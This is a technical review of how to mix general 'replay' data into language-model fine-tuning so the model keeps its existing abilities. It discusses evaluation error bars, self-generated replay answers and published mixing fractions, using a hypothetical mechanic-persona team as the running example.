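A test contains only a sample of the prompts it could have contained, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of prompts)

At 70% accuracy on 541 prompts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 541) = 0.0197, or about 2 points. An unpaired comparison treats the two models' scores as independent, so the standard error of their difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or about ±5.5 points, so a measured loss of 3 points could easily be chance. The team would need about 1,800 prompts for a measured 3-point difference to reach the 95% threshold, and about 3,700 for an 80% chance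 of detecting a true loss of that size.

A paired comparison can detect smaller losses with the same prompts. It uses the difference on each prompt, so prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, add almost nothing to the noise. A 3-point loss on 541 prompts is a net loss of 16 prompts. If the fine-tuned model fails 40 prompts that the original model got right and gets 24 right that the original failed, the standard error is about √(40 + 24) / 541, or 1.5 points, which is half the loss. If those counts are 80 and 64, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the same net loss is again within the noise.

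Pairing alone may therefore not be enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when each model answers once, the paired error is usually close to the error of a single score, which would be about 2 points here. Much of the remaining noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt, and averaging several answers reduces it. For 164 programming problems at 50% accuracy, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. A fine-tuned model and its initial model are closely related, which should make even smaller differences detectable. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), because this can change the score itself.

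Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same is true of ten paraphrases of one request to the mechanic.

Small test sets make close comparisons unreliable. Shi and colleagues used 120 IFEval prompts, for which the standard error at 70% accuracy is 4.2 points. They estimated the uncertainty of their combined score by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping all methods' answers to each question together. In the table above, replay's lead over RAFT at equal weights was within the margin of error.

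### Repeating the training run

All of these calculations describe one trained model. Training again on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model, because the seed changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the adapter. Scores therefore vary between runs, and testing on more prompts wouldn't reduce that variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that it was about twice as large as the sampling error of 3.4 points on its 1,000-item benchmark.

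The problem also affects behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models that differed only in the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

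Shi and colleagues trained with their replay method three times in each setting. For SmolLM3 in the engineering field, MMLU changed by −4.56, −4.56 and −0.35 points. A team that saw only the third run would conclude that the method had barely lowered the MMLU score.

The standard deviation of the combined score across runs reached 2.4 points for replay and 5.3 for RAFT. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two recipes run three times each still has a standard error of about 2 points. If the mechanic team can do only a few runs, it will learn more from repeating two setups, one without general data and one with a promising mixture, than from trying many mixing fractions once each.

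## Choosing which general data to add

The mechanic team could take general data from five sources: the initial model's pretraining text, web text used as a substitute for it, the data from the model's original post-training (instruction tuning and any later stages), a public instruction set, or answers generated by the initial model. For each source, the team has to ask whether it can get the data, which abilities the data exercise, and how close the data are to what the initial model would generate.

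Closeness matters because the purpose of replay is to keep the model where it is. Take the earlier example of a question to which the initial model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Under the ordinary next-token loss, the gradient on the raw score for "yes" is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 when the training text contains "yes", and 0.8 when it contains "no". If the initial model wrote the answers, the average is

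0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

so replay exerts no pull, on average, until the target data start to move the model. Now suppose a public dataset answers "no" half the time. The average becomes 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, and training lowers the score for "yes" from the first step, although nobody wanted that answer to change.

| Source | Can the team get it? | What it exercises | Closeness to the initial model |
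|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining text | Only for a few fully open models | Facts, languages, code; little chat | Close to the pretrained model, less so to the chat model |
| Substitute web text | Yes | Much the same | Uncertain |
| Original post-training data | Only for a few fully open models | Chat, instructions, reasoning | Close |
| Public instruction set | Yes | Varies from set to set | Often in another model's or person's style |
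| The initial model's own answers | Yes, for the cost of generating them | Whatever the prompts ask for | Closest |

Substitute web text is easy to find, but in one experiment by Marek and colleagues, next-token training on it caused more forgetting than using no replay. A KL penalty on the same text avoided the problem. Most teams will therefore choose between a public instruction set and the model's own answers.

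### The InstructReplay comparison

Shi and colleagues made that comparison in the fact-learning experiments described earlier. They used three models with about 4 billion parameters each: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The facts came from engineering documents and from biomedical articles published after the models' release. They tested each model in both fields, for a total of six settings.

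The general data used 9,600 prompts from a public instruction collection, 1,920 each for instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Each initial model answered every prompt once, in at most 512 tokens, and these replay answers replaced the collection's own. Training ran for 300 steps, each with 32 target sequences and 32 replay sequences, so general data made up 50% of the examples. Because the replay answers were much longer than the target answers, the general data had roughly ten times as many tokens as the target data.

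In their main method, InstructReplay, a KL penalty on the saved answers trains the model to match the initial model's full next-token probabilities at every position. They multiplied this penalty by a replay weight of 0.25. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

- Unprompted samples replace the prompts and answers with text that the model writes from its beginning-of-text marker alone, with no user request and no chat format. The number of replayed response tokens stays the same.
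- Dataset answers keep the prompts but use the answers that came with the public collection, with the ordinary next-token loss.
- Own answers as tokens keep the model's saved answers but use the next-token loss in place of the KL penalty.

The table gives forgetting in points, averaged over the two fields for each model.

| General data | What the model learns to match | SmolLM3 | Qwen3 | Phi-4-mini | Average |
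|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0 | 20.0 | 30.2 | 28.1 |
| Unprompted samples | full probabilities | 6.4 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Dataset answers | tokens | 10.9 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Own answers | tokens | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Own answers | full probabilities | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

All four kinds of replay removed most of the forgetting, and none reduced learning much. Average acquisition was 15.2 points without replay and between 15.0 and 15.7 with it.

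With the same prompts and loss, average forgetting was 7.5 points with the dataset's answers and 3.1 with the model's own. Most of this gap comes from SmolLM3 and Phi-4-mini. For Qwen3 it was about one point, and in the biomedical field the dataset's answers did very slightly better. For some models, a good public dataset might therefore be nearly as safe as the model's own answers, but a team would have to test this.

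The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the dataset. Shi and colleagues cut its longer answers at 512 tokens and then added an end-of-turn marker, which teaches the model to stop mid-answer. The models' own answers had that marker only if the model had finished on its own.

The context also mattered, since the unprompted samples left almost four times as much forgetting as InstructReplay, despite coming from the same models and using the same loss and number of tokens. Shi and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the target answers without any general data, and forgetting was still 20.6 points. That variant constrained only about a tenth as many tokens, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the result fits OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, where a KL penalty on customer prompts didn't fully protect reading comprehension.

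The ranking is less certain for individual models than for the average. On the combined score, InstructReplay's lead over unprompted samples exceeded the margin of error in four of the six settings, and its lead over the dataset's answers did so in two. Using full probabilities rather than tokens made no difference distinguishable from chance.

### Why short target answers did so much damage

The initial models' answers to general prompts averaged about 340 tokens, more than ten times the length of the target answers, and the fine-tuned models answered everything else in the same short style as the targets. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the initial SmolLM3 wrote 155 words. After fine-tuning on biomedical facts, it wrote one eight-word sentence that started with a capital letter. With InstructReplay, it wrote a 195-word letter in lowercase.

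With short answers, the IFEval pass rate fell by 55 points or more on requirements about format, openings or endings, specific content, and combinations of instructions. It fell by only 11 points on length requirements, even though many IFEval prompts set a minimum word count that short answers might be expected to miss.

For questions that the initial model had answered correctly, Shi and colleagues also compared the length of each fine-tuned model's answer with the original. Answers between 0.8 and 1.25 times as long as the original failed 15% to 20% of the time, depending on the test, while those less than a quarter as long failed 70% to 84% of the time. Much longer answers also failed more often, so the risk seems to come from departing from the initial model's way of answering, most commonly by giving shorter answers.

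This helps explain the order of the results. The median IFEval answer was 11% of its original length without replay, 62% with unprompted samples, 74% with the dataset's answers and 85% with InstructReplay. Unprompted samples look like web pages, stories or program files, and contain few examples of an assistant working through a user's request.

The mechanic's terse conversations might do similar damage, although the team wants some of that brevity and Shi and colleagues didn't test a persona.

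### When a public instruction set misfires

Replaying the dataset's answers lowered SmolLM3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 18.2 points in the engineering setting and 12.3 in the biomedical one. The score had barely changed without replay, so in this case adding the general data caused the drop.

Shi and colleagues found that 986 of the collection's 1,920 academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, repeating the one SmolLM3's chat template had already placed in the prompt. This repetition was an obvious possible cause of the problem. After training, the model gave a probability of about 0.3 to starting its own answers with a second empty block.

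After the block was removed from all 986 answers, the retrained model stopped producing it, but MMLU didn't recover. Mathematics scores fell further, and average forgetting rose from about 11 points to about 15. The cause of the remaining loss was not identified. A team that uses a public set should check that its answers match the model's own chat format, but correctly formatted answers can still cause forgetting.

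### How strongly to weight the replay

For two of the models, Shi and colleagues tested four replay weights on the engineering facts, always with equal numbers of target and replay sequences.

| Replay weight | SmolLM3 acquisition | SmolLM3 forgetting | Qwen3 acquisition | Qwen3 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 25.1 | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
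| 4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

A weight of 0.25 provided almost all of the protection. Raising the weight sixteenfold reduced forgetting by a fifth of a point for Qwen3 and increased it slightly for SmolLM3, but it also reduced what Qwen3 learned by a quarter. By the identity λ = p/(1 − p), a weight of 0.25 is as strong as a mixture in which 20% of the examples are general, so the penalty was fairly mild even though half of the sequences were general. The researchers chose 0.25 using these two settings, so the other four are a fairer test of it. Forgetting with InstructReplay stayed below 4.3 points in all four.

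The study has limits that matter for anyone who wants to copy it. It trained small models for a short time, and its general tests measured mostly the abilities that the replay prompts covered. Its target data also taught facts, and a replay weight that leaves factual learning intact could still weaken a persona.

### Other evidence for letting the model write its own replay

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, that a model's own answers could replace real training data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a series of tasks such as summarization and translation. Before each new task, they showed the base model two examples of an earlier task and had it write more. The newest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, because the base model's were often poor and lacked what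 later training had taught. Finally, they grouped the examples by similarity and kept those near the center of each group.

ROUGE-L measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. After five tasks, Llama-2-7b's average ROUGE-L score was 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 with a random 10% of the real examples, and 52.2 with synthetic ones. Training on all five tasks at once gave 53.1.

In their side experiments, real prompts with regenerated answers worked better than real prompts with the original answers. Shi and colleagues later found the same pattern. Random selection did about as well as the grouping step, so the mechanic team can leave that step out.

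Synthetic data had a smaller advantage on general ability. Fine-tuning Alpaca-7b, an instruction-following model, on the same five tasks without rehearsal lowered its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 21.1% to 8.8%. The win rate was 19.7% with synthetic data for rehearsal and 20.1% with 10% of Alpaca's original instruction data. On MMLU, neither recovered even half of the loss. This result gives a team no reason to prefer synthetic data if it can get the original post-training data.

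Teams can avoid choosing prompts by training on responses that the model generates without any external prompt, as Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) did in *Context-free synthetic data mitigates forgetting*. This is attractive when a team doesn't know which abilities to protect. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that unprompted samples work less well for chat models. However, Shi and colleagues used Marek and colleagues' sampling procedure within their own training recipe, so they didn't test Bansal and Sanghavi's method directly. Results may also depend on how researchers measure forgetting. Marek and colleagues almost eliminated forgetting in a chat model with unprompted samples, but they measured it on three tests of science and general knowledge. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the losses that remained with unprompted samples were in written answers, while MMLU scores fell by less than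 a point.

In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) had the model write the prompts as well, but within its chat format. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request. They repeated this 100,000 times. These requests are meant to resemble those in the model's unpublished instruction data, and they included a good deal of code, mathematics and reasoning.

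They then mixed the reconstructed data with medical questions and answers, making the mix 83% general data (they don't say whether by examples or tokens). They did the same with eight public instruction sets and compared the results.

| General data | Hard mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no fine-tuning | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Eight public sets (range) | 15.4–22.3 | 35.9–38.8 |
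| Reconstructed prompts, one answer from the model | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Reconstructed prompts, best of three answers from the model | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Reconstructed prompts, best of nine answers from three models | 23.3 | 39.2 |

The choice of public set made a large difference on hard mathematics. Evol-Instruct, the best of the public sets, gave the same average score as the model's own unfiltered answers, while the model trained with GenQA lost almost eight points on mathematics. Filtering and using outside models such as GPT-4 added only 0.4 points in total, too little to justify generating and judging nine answers per prompt. Answers from stronger models also teach the model something new as well as preserving its existing abilities.

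This finding comes from one model, and the result tables include no run on the medical data alone. It is therefore unclear how much the model would have forgotten without general data, especially since Ding and Wang's learning rate was one-tenth of the one Shi and colleagues used.

### Combining original and self-generated data

A team with a fully open model doesn't have to choose. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, started from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose developer, NVIDIA, has published both its pretraining and its post-training data. He used LoRA to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and better use of a computer's command line. The general data came in three parts:

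| General data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chat and instruction prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| The model's longer reasoning outputs | 2,060 | 3.3 million |
| Original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |

Together these made up 22% of the mixture counted in examples but only about 10% counted in tokens, because the command-line transcripts were so long. (The token figures describe the full examples, and training used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens.)

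The finished model kept its abilities. It scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93.6% before. Its IFEval score with reasoning switched on stayed at 90.2%, and it improved on Welsh and command-line tasks. But Drayson reports no run of the large model without replay, so the general data may not be why the model kept its abilities. LoRA with a low learning rate might have caused little forgetting anyway.

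Drayson's trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter version gave mixed results for self-generated replay. With reasoning on, IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. In a second set of runs, with reasoning off, the model with replay kept its mathematics score but lost almost four points on IFEval. The replay prompts were chat and instructions, but given this second result, the lack of mathematics prompts may not explain the drop in mathematics in the first set. Drayson changed other settings between runs and warns against reading them as controlled tests.

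Because of the trials, he decided to add the original instruction data for the large model. This is a sensible precaution for any team that can get such data, since it covers requests the team might not think to write prompts for.

### How to build a self-generated set

For most teams, the initial model's own answers are the best default. A team can generate them with any model it can run, they take little compute, and the controlled evidence favors them. Shi and colleagues needed at most about two GPU-hours per model to generate 4.9 million tokens of unprompted text, which is more than the roughly 3 million tokens in their replay answers. The mechanic team could proceed as follows.

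1. Spread the prompts over the abilities that the model must keep. The team can take prompts from a public instruction set and discard the answers, as Shi and colleagues did. It should add French and Python explicitly, and vary the kind of answer each prompt calls for, from a one-line reply to a full program. Ding and Wang's trick of letting the model write user requests can fill gaps that the team didn't foresee, but it gives less control over coverage.

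2. Remove test items before generating anything. If a prompt also appears in the test panel, the fine-tuned model's score will overstate how well replay protects similar questions. Shi and colleagues searched for exact matches, prompts contained in test questions, and shared short sequences. This doesn't catch rewordings, so the team should read through the closest pairs as well.

3. Generate the answers in the model's own chat template, with the system prompt and settings that users will have. If the model has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, the set should contain both kinds of answer, as Drayson's does. During training, the loss should apply only to the answer tokens, since the aim isn't to teach the model to write user requests.

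4. Sample one answer per prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The zero-pull calculation at the start depends on this. If the team always took the most likely answer, the replay set would say "yes" every time, and next-token training would push its probability from 0.8 towards 1.

5. Leave unfinished answers open. A limit of 512 tokens cut off between 34% and 41% of the answers in Shi and colleagues' sets. Adding an end-of-turn marker to those would teach the model to stop early, so the team should either omit the marker or raise the limit.

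6. Filter for faults and leave style alone. The team should remove broken text, endless repetition and unsafe content, but it doesn't need to keep only correct or elegant answers. Shi and colleagues didn't filter for correctness at all. Heavy selection makes the set less like the model, which is the property that made it useful. For a persona, the team should also remove answers in which the model gives its old name or developer. Drayson's pipeline removed 64,157 such examples from the instruction data that he translated into Welsh.

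As a last check, the team can compute the initial model's loss on the finished set and on a public set with the same prompts. The loss should normally be lower on the finished set, because the model wrote those answers itself. If it isn't, the template or the sampling is probably wrong.

### When the model's own answers are the wrong choice

Self-generated replay preserves whatever the initial model does, including the fault that the fine-tuning is meant to correct. Suppose a team wants to stop a model from flattering users, and the model flatters in 30% of its answers. If the team mixes 2,000 target conversations with 2,000 of the model's own answers, about 600 of those answers will contain flattery and reinforce it. The same problem arises when a team wants to reduce over-refusal and its replay set contains the model's needless refusals.

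Removing the 600 answers works for the next-token loss, because the remaining text contains no flattery. It only partly works for a KL penalty, because the initial model still gives some probability to a flattering opening at the first word of every remaining answer, and the penalty trains the new model to match that probability. With a KL penalty, the team should leave out the prompts that tend to elicit flattery, or write corrected answers for them and train on those with the next-token loss.

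The model's answers are also a poor choice for an ability it never had, because replay can keep a weak ability at its present level but can't improve it. Nemotron 3 Super doesn't officially support Welsh, so Drayson used professional translations and Welsh conversations produced by another model.

A similar problem arises when an earlier round of narrow training has already damaged the model, because training on the model's own answers would preserve the damage. If the team still has the checkpoint from before that round, it can use that checkpoint to write the general answers, though this may undo some of what the earlier round taught.

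The model's ordinary answers are correct but not in the mechanic's voice. If the model should speak as the mechanic in every conversation, the team may need to rewrite the general answers in his voice. For a refusal policy, the team would need to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

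## Deciding how much general data to add

Published recommendations for the mixing fraction range from 1% to more than half, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used eight pretraining examples for every episode. Some of this spread reflects real differences between experiments, and some comes from counting different things. The mechanic team should therefore decide which units to use before adopting a published figure.

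### Which share the loss sees

Suppose each of the mechanic's 2,000 conversations has 150 reply tokens, and the rest is user text that doesn't count toward the loss. The team adds 500 general replies of 340 tokens each. General data then make up 20% of the examples (500 of 2,500) but 36% of the reply tokens (170,000 of 470,000).

Averaging the loss over all reply tokens weights the general data by its 36% share of tokens, so the general loss gets 0.57 times the weight of the target loss. Averaging within each reply first weights it by its 20% share of replies, which lowers that figure to 0.25. A token in a general reply then counts 0.44 times as much as a token in one of the mechanic's replies.

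A team that sets its training program to average the loss over tokens can end up averaging by example without noticing. If the GPU has room for only one reply at a time, the program may compute one average per reply and then give those averages equal weight.

The gap between general data's share of examples and its share of tokens grows as the target replies get shorter. If the target set is 2,000 refusals of 40 tokens each, it has only 80,000 tokens, and the same 500 general replies are still 20% of the examples but 68% of the tokens. The choice of unit also matters when a team converts a recipe's percentage into a number of replies. For the mechanic, "10% general data" means 222 general replies if the recipe counts examples and 98 if it counts tokens.

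Raw text adds another complication, because the loss usually applies to every token of a document but only to the reply in a conversation. *AutoIndexer* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with LoRA and computed the loss on the full sequence. Its instruction mix included about 7% raw web text and Python code. If a team copies such a recipe by counting whole conversations but applies the loss only to replies, the raw text will have a larger share of the loss than the recipe's percentage suggests. It is safest to record how many tokens from each source enter the loss, along with the averaging method.

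### A scaling law for forgetting

The most systematic evidence for a small mixing fraction comes from Bethune and colleagues, whose domain experiments also produced the 1% figure quoted earlier. They fine-tuned models of five sizes on five amounts of text from each of 12 domains, with p at 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They took each result from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target text. Every training sequence was 1,024 tokens long, so p is the same whether measured in examples or tokens.

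For each domain, they fitted this formula:

rise in pretraining loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct target tokens, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ between domains. Forgetting decreases with N, and it increases with D because a larger target set takes more steps to learn, which gives the model more time to drift. In the formula, mixing multiplies N, so adding pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger.

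For arXiv papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. At p = 1%, the multiplier is 1 + 5.44 = 6.44, so the first term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. The same calculation gives the reductions below for other domains and fractions.

| Target text | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal opinions (Free Law) | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Enron emails | 1.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 7.5-fold |
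| arXiv papers | 1.4-fold | 4.0-fold | 12-fold |
| Generated mathematics (DM Mathematics) | 5.6-fold | 28-fold | 93-fold |

The benefit is largest for DM Mathematics, which differs most from ordinary web text and causes severe forgetting without replay. The mechanic's replies are ordinary English in an unusual tone, so it isn't obvious which row's data they would resemble.

These factors apply only to the first term and do not change E. For arXiv text with 600,000 target tokens, E is 0.06. For the smallest model, with 41 million parameters, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.25 without mixing and 0.11 at p = 1%. For the largest, with 1.27 billion, it predicts 0.075 without mixing and 0.064 at p = 1%. Most of the larger model's predicted forgetting comes from E, which mixing cannot reduce.

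Bethune and colleagues attribute E, the small loss of general ability that remains at every mixing fraction, to the learning rate. Their pretraining ended at a hundredth of its peak learning rate, and their fine-tuning used a constant thirtieth of that peak. Training at this higher rate undoes some of the progress from the end of pretraining, even if all the data are pretraining text. A team that sees this loss should therefore try a lower learning rate before adding more data.

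The formula is also too imprecise for a team with a large model to use in choosing between 1% and 3% general data. Its average error is 0.49% of the pretraining loss. If that loss is 3, the error is about 0.015, which is more than the 0.011 reduction in loss that the formula predicts from 1% mixing for the 1.27-billion-parameter model. The formula does show that forgetting falls quickly with the first few percent of general data and slowly after that.

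The bigger limitation for the mechanic team is that Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting as loss on pretraining text. They trained all the weights of base models, which had never learned to chat, and didn't test whether a model still wrote complete answers, followed instructions or refused sensibly. A chat model can get much worse at these while its loss on web pages changes only slightly.

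### One percent of a long run is a lot of text

In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs with 1% pretraining data (p = 1%), the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences each. By then the model had trained on 59 million tokens, about 600,000 of them from pretraining data. It had not repeated any pretraining text, but it would have gone through even the largest target set, at 30 million tokens, nearly twice.

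The mechanic team's run would be much shorter. Three passes over 300,000 reply tokens come to 900,000 tokens, so a 1% share is about 9,000 general tokens, or 27 replies. The domain experiment used the same fraction but about 65 times as much text, and 27 replies can hardly cover French, Python and everything else the model should keep. At the other extreme, Shi and colleagues used roughly 3 million replay tokens to protect chat models that were learning short facts.

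Longer runs need more distinct general text. Bethune and colleagues limited the pool of pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens for their smallest model, with arXiv as the target and p at 1%. When the target set was small, training ended early and a very small pool was enough. When it was large, the model saw the same general text many times and overfitted to it, and the pretraining loss rose. A team should therefore use new general replies on each pass over the target data if it can, which takes little effort when the initial model writes them.

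### An earlier "1%" that was closer to a third

The idea that 1% is enough also has an older source. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) took T0, an instruction-following model trained on 50 datasets, and taught it new tasks such as simplifying text and writing haiku while replaying 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the old data. Without replay, the 3-billion-parameter model lost its performance on 12 datasets it had never trained on. With 0.25% replay, that performance was almost stable, and with 1% it didn't decline. The amount of replay didn't visibly affect how well the model learned the new task.

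But their percentage is the share of each old dataset they kept. They set each old dataset at 100,000 examples, so keeping 1% of 50 datasets gave 50,000 examples. If the new task also had 100,000 examples, general data made up a third of the examples in the mixture. Even the 0.25% setting gives 12,500 old examples, or 11% of the mixture.

Scialom and colleagues then taught the model eight new tasks in a row, adding 1% of each finished task to the replay data.

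| Model | Old training tasks, before | After | Unseen tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| 11 billion parameters | 54.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

One of the eight tasks was writing tweets in the style of a named celebrity, which is closer to a persona than the targets in most replay studies. A classifier trained to recognize the celebrities' writing scored the 3-billion-parameter model at 54.4 before training and 74.8 after the full sequence of tasks. This is mildly encouraging for using replay when training a persona, although each prompt named the style to use, so the task didn't test whether the model would use the celebrity's voice over its own without being told to.

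### The number of examples matters as well as the share

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, conclude that the amount of data for each ability matters more than the ratio between them. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and ShareGPT, a collection of about 86,000 user conversations with chatbots. They kept all the mathematics and code and varied the amount of chat from 1/256 of ShareGPT to the whole set. Mathematics scores hardly changed. Code scores fluctuated, which the researchers attribute to the code in ShareGPT.

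They also found that chat ability appeared with only about 1,000 ShareGPT examples and improved slowly after that. Their models were learning to chat from scratch, and an initial model that already chats well might need fewer examples to stay that way. Still, this suggests that a team should consider the number of examples for each ability as well as the overall percentage.

Their replay test ran in the opposite direction from the mechanic's case. The models first learned math and code, then trained on chat, either alone or with 1/256 of the earlier math and code data mixed in. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

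| Model | Mathematics only | Then chat, no replay | Then chat, with 1/256 replay | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 49.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 | 56% |
| 13 billion | 51.4 | 40.5 | 46.5 | 55% |
| 33 billion | 57.9 | 44.2 | 56.4 | 89% |

With this small amount of replay, the models' chat ratings stayed the same or rose slightly, but almost half of the loss remained in the two smaller models. When Dong and colleagues raised the replayed fraction from 1/256 towards 1/4, mathematics and code improved but chat got worse.

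### What the replay contains can outweigh how much there is

In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter varied the replay share. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model, on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles such as working out which room Mary is in. The general data came from DCLM-Edu, a collection of educational web text. They tested replay shares of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, counted in tokens, at each of five training lengths from 10 million to 1 billion tokens.

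Mixing in 5% to 10% general data was enough to maintain the average score on eight general tests, and larger shares didn't meaningfully improve it. No run used 0% or 1%, so the results don't show how much the model would have forgotten without general data, or whether less than 5% would have been enough.

The result was very different on a ninth test, GSM8K, where the model needed more than 80% replay to keep its score. The researchers looked for answers that the scoring program had failed to read and found none. In one example, the base model correctly multiplied 16 table legs by 2 screws, while the trained model skipped that step. The researchers suspected that DCLM-Edu contained too little mathematics, since SmolLM2's original pretraining had included extra mathematical text.

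Replacing 15% of the replay data with AugGSM8K, a set of math word problems, eliminated the loss in math performance at every replay share from 5% to 25% and raised scores well above the base model's. At a 5% share, the math problems made up only 0.75% of all training tokens, yet scores were higher than with a mixture that was four fifths general web text. AugGSM8K closely resembles the test, so part of the gain is new learning rather than retention. Even so, a team whose model forgets one ability should add examples of that ability before raising the overall replay share.

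*AutoIndexer* used a similar fix. After LoRA fine-tuning on instructions alone, the model got worse on tests that put several worked examples and the real question in a single turn, a format absent from the instruction data. The developers used about 17% of the final mixture to correct this regression. The only reason to add this data was that their tests used that format.

### An experiment that favored 60%

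Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found a much higher figure. They trained the pretrained checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose pretraining data are public, for 1 billion tokens on mixtures of pretraining text and mathematics. They varied the share of pretraining text and the learning rate, and tested each model on GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU.

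GSM8K scores were generally highest with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered MMLU scores. About 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave the best balance. OLMo-2's developers had used about 50% pretraining text at the corresponding stage.

Kalra and colleagues had predicted a share of about 70% before training on any of the mixtures, using a measurement that a fine-tuning team could copy. For each candidate mixture, they computed the update from one training step without applying it. They then scaled the update up or down to find the smallest learning rate at which it would increase the pretraining loss. A low value means that even a small step causes forgetting. With a good starting guess, the search takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

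When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sensitive as the losses on the other tasks. When it was almost all pretraining text, the mathematics and MMLU losses were more sensitive. The curves crossed near 70% pretraining text, which allowed the highest learning rate without raising any of the losses. The mechanic team could run the same check on its general data, but the prediction worked for one model and one target, which is a weak basis for skipping the actual runs. The check also describes a single training step, and the damage may build up differently over hundreds of steps.

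### Why both 1% and 60% can be right

| Study | Share reported | What the percentage counts | How the study judged forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 1% | Sequences of equal length | Loss on pretraining text |
| Scialom and colleagues | 1% | Part of each old dataset; up to a third of the mixture | Scores on old and unseen tasks |
| Spiegelhalter and colleagues | 5–10% | Tokens | Eight multiple-choice tests |
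| Kalra and colleagues | About 60% | Pretraining text in the mixture | MMLU, balanced against gains on GSM8K |

Units explain the distance between the two 1% results, which describe very different mixtures. They don't explain the gap between 1% and 60%.

Much of that gap comes from the studies using different measures. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can stay low while a model loses a skill that web text rarely exercises. In the same models, Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that 5% general data was enough for the multiple-choice tests, but 80% was not enough for written mathematics. The studies' goals also differed, since Kalra and colleagues looked for the best compromise between a new ability and an old one rather than the smallest amount of replay that prevents forgetting.

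Target data that look unlike anything in pretraining cause more forgetting, but in Bethune and colleagues' fits, a little replay also helps most with such data. Problems seem to arise when the general data don't cover the ability at risk, as with DCLM-Edu and mathematics.

Learning rates and training lengths differ as well. Kalra and colleagues trained for 1 billion tokens, over 3,000 times the mechanic's 300,000 reply tokens, and their best share of general data applied to a particular learning rate. A higher rate moves the model further with each step, so the general data has more change to counteract. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but their model was much smaller and their target and test also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the rate.

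None of these experiments taught a model a persona or a refusal policy. The closest was the celebrity tweets task, which was one of eight. The team can use the percentages from these experiments to choose which settings to try, but it has to find the right percentage itself.

### A sweep for the mechanic team

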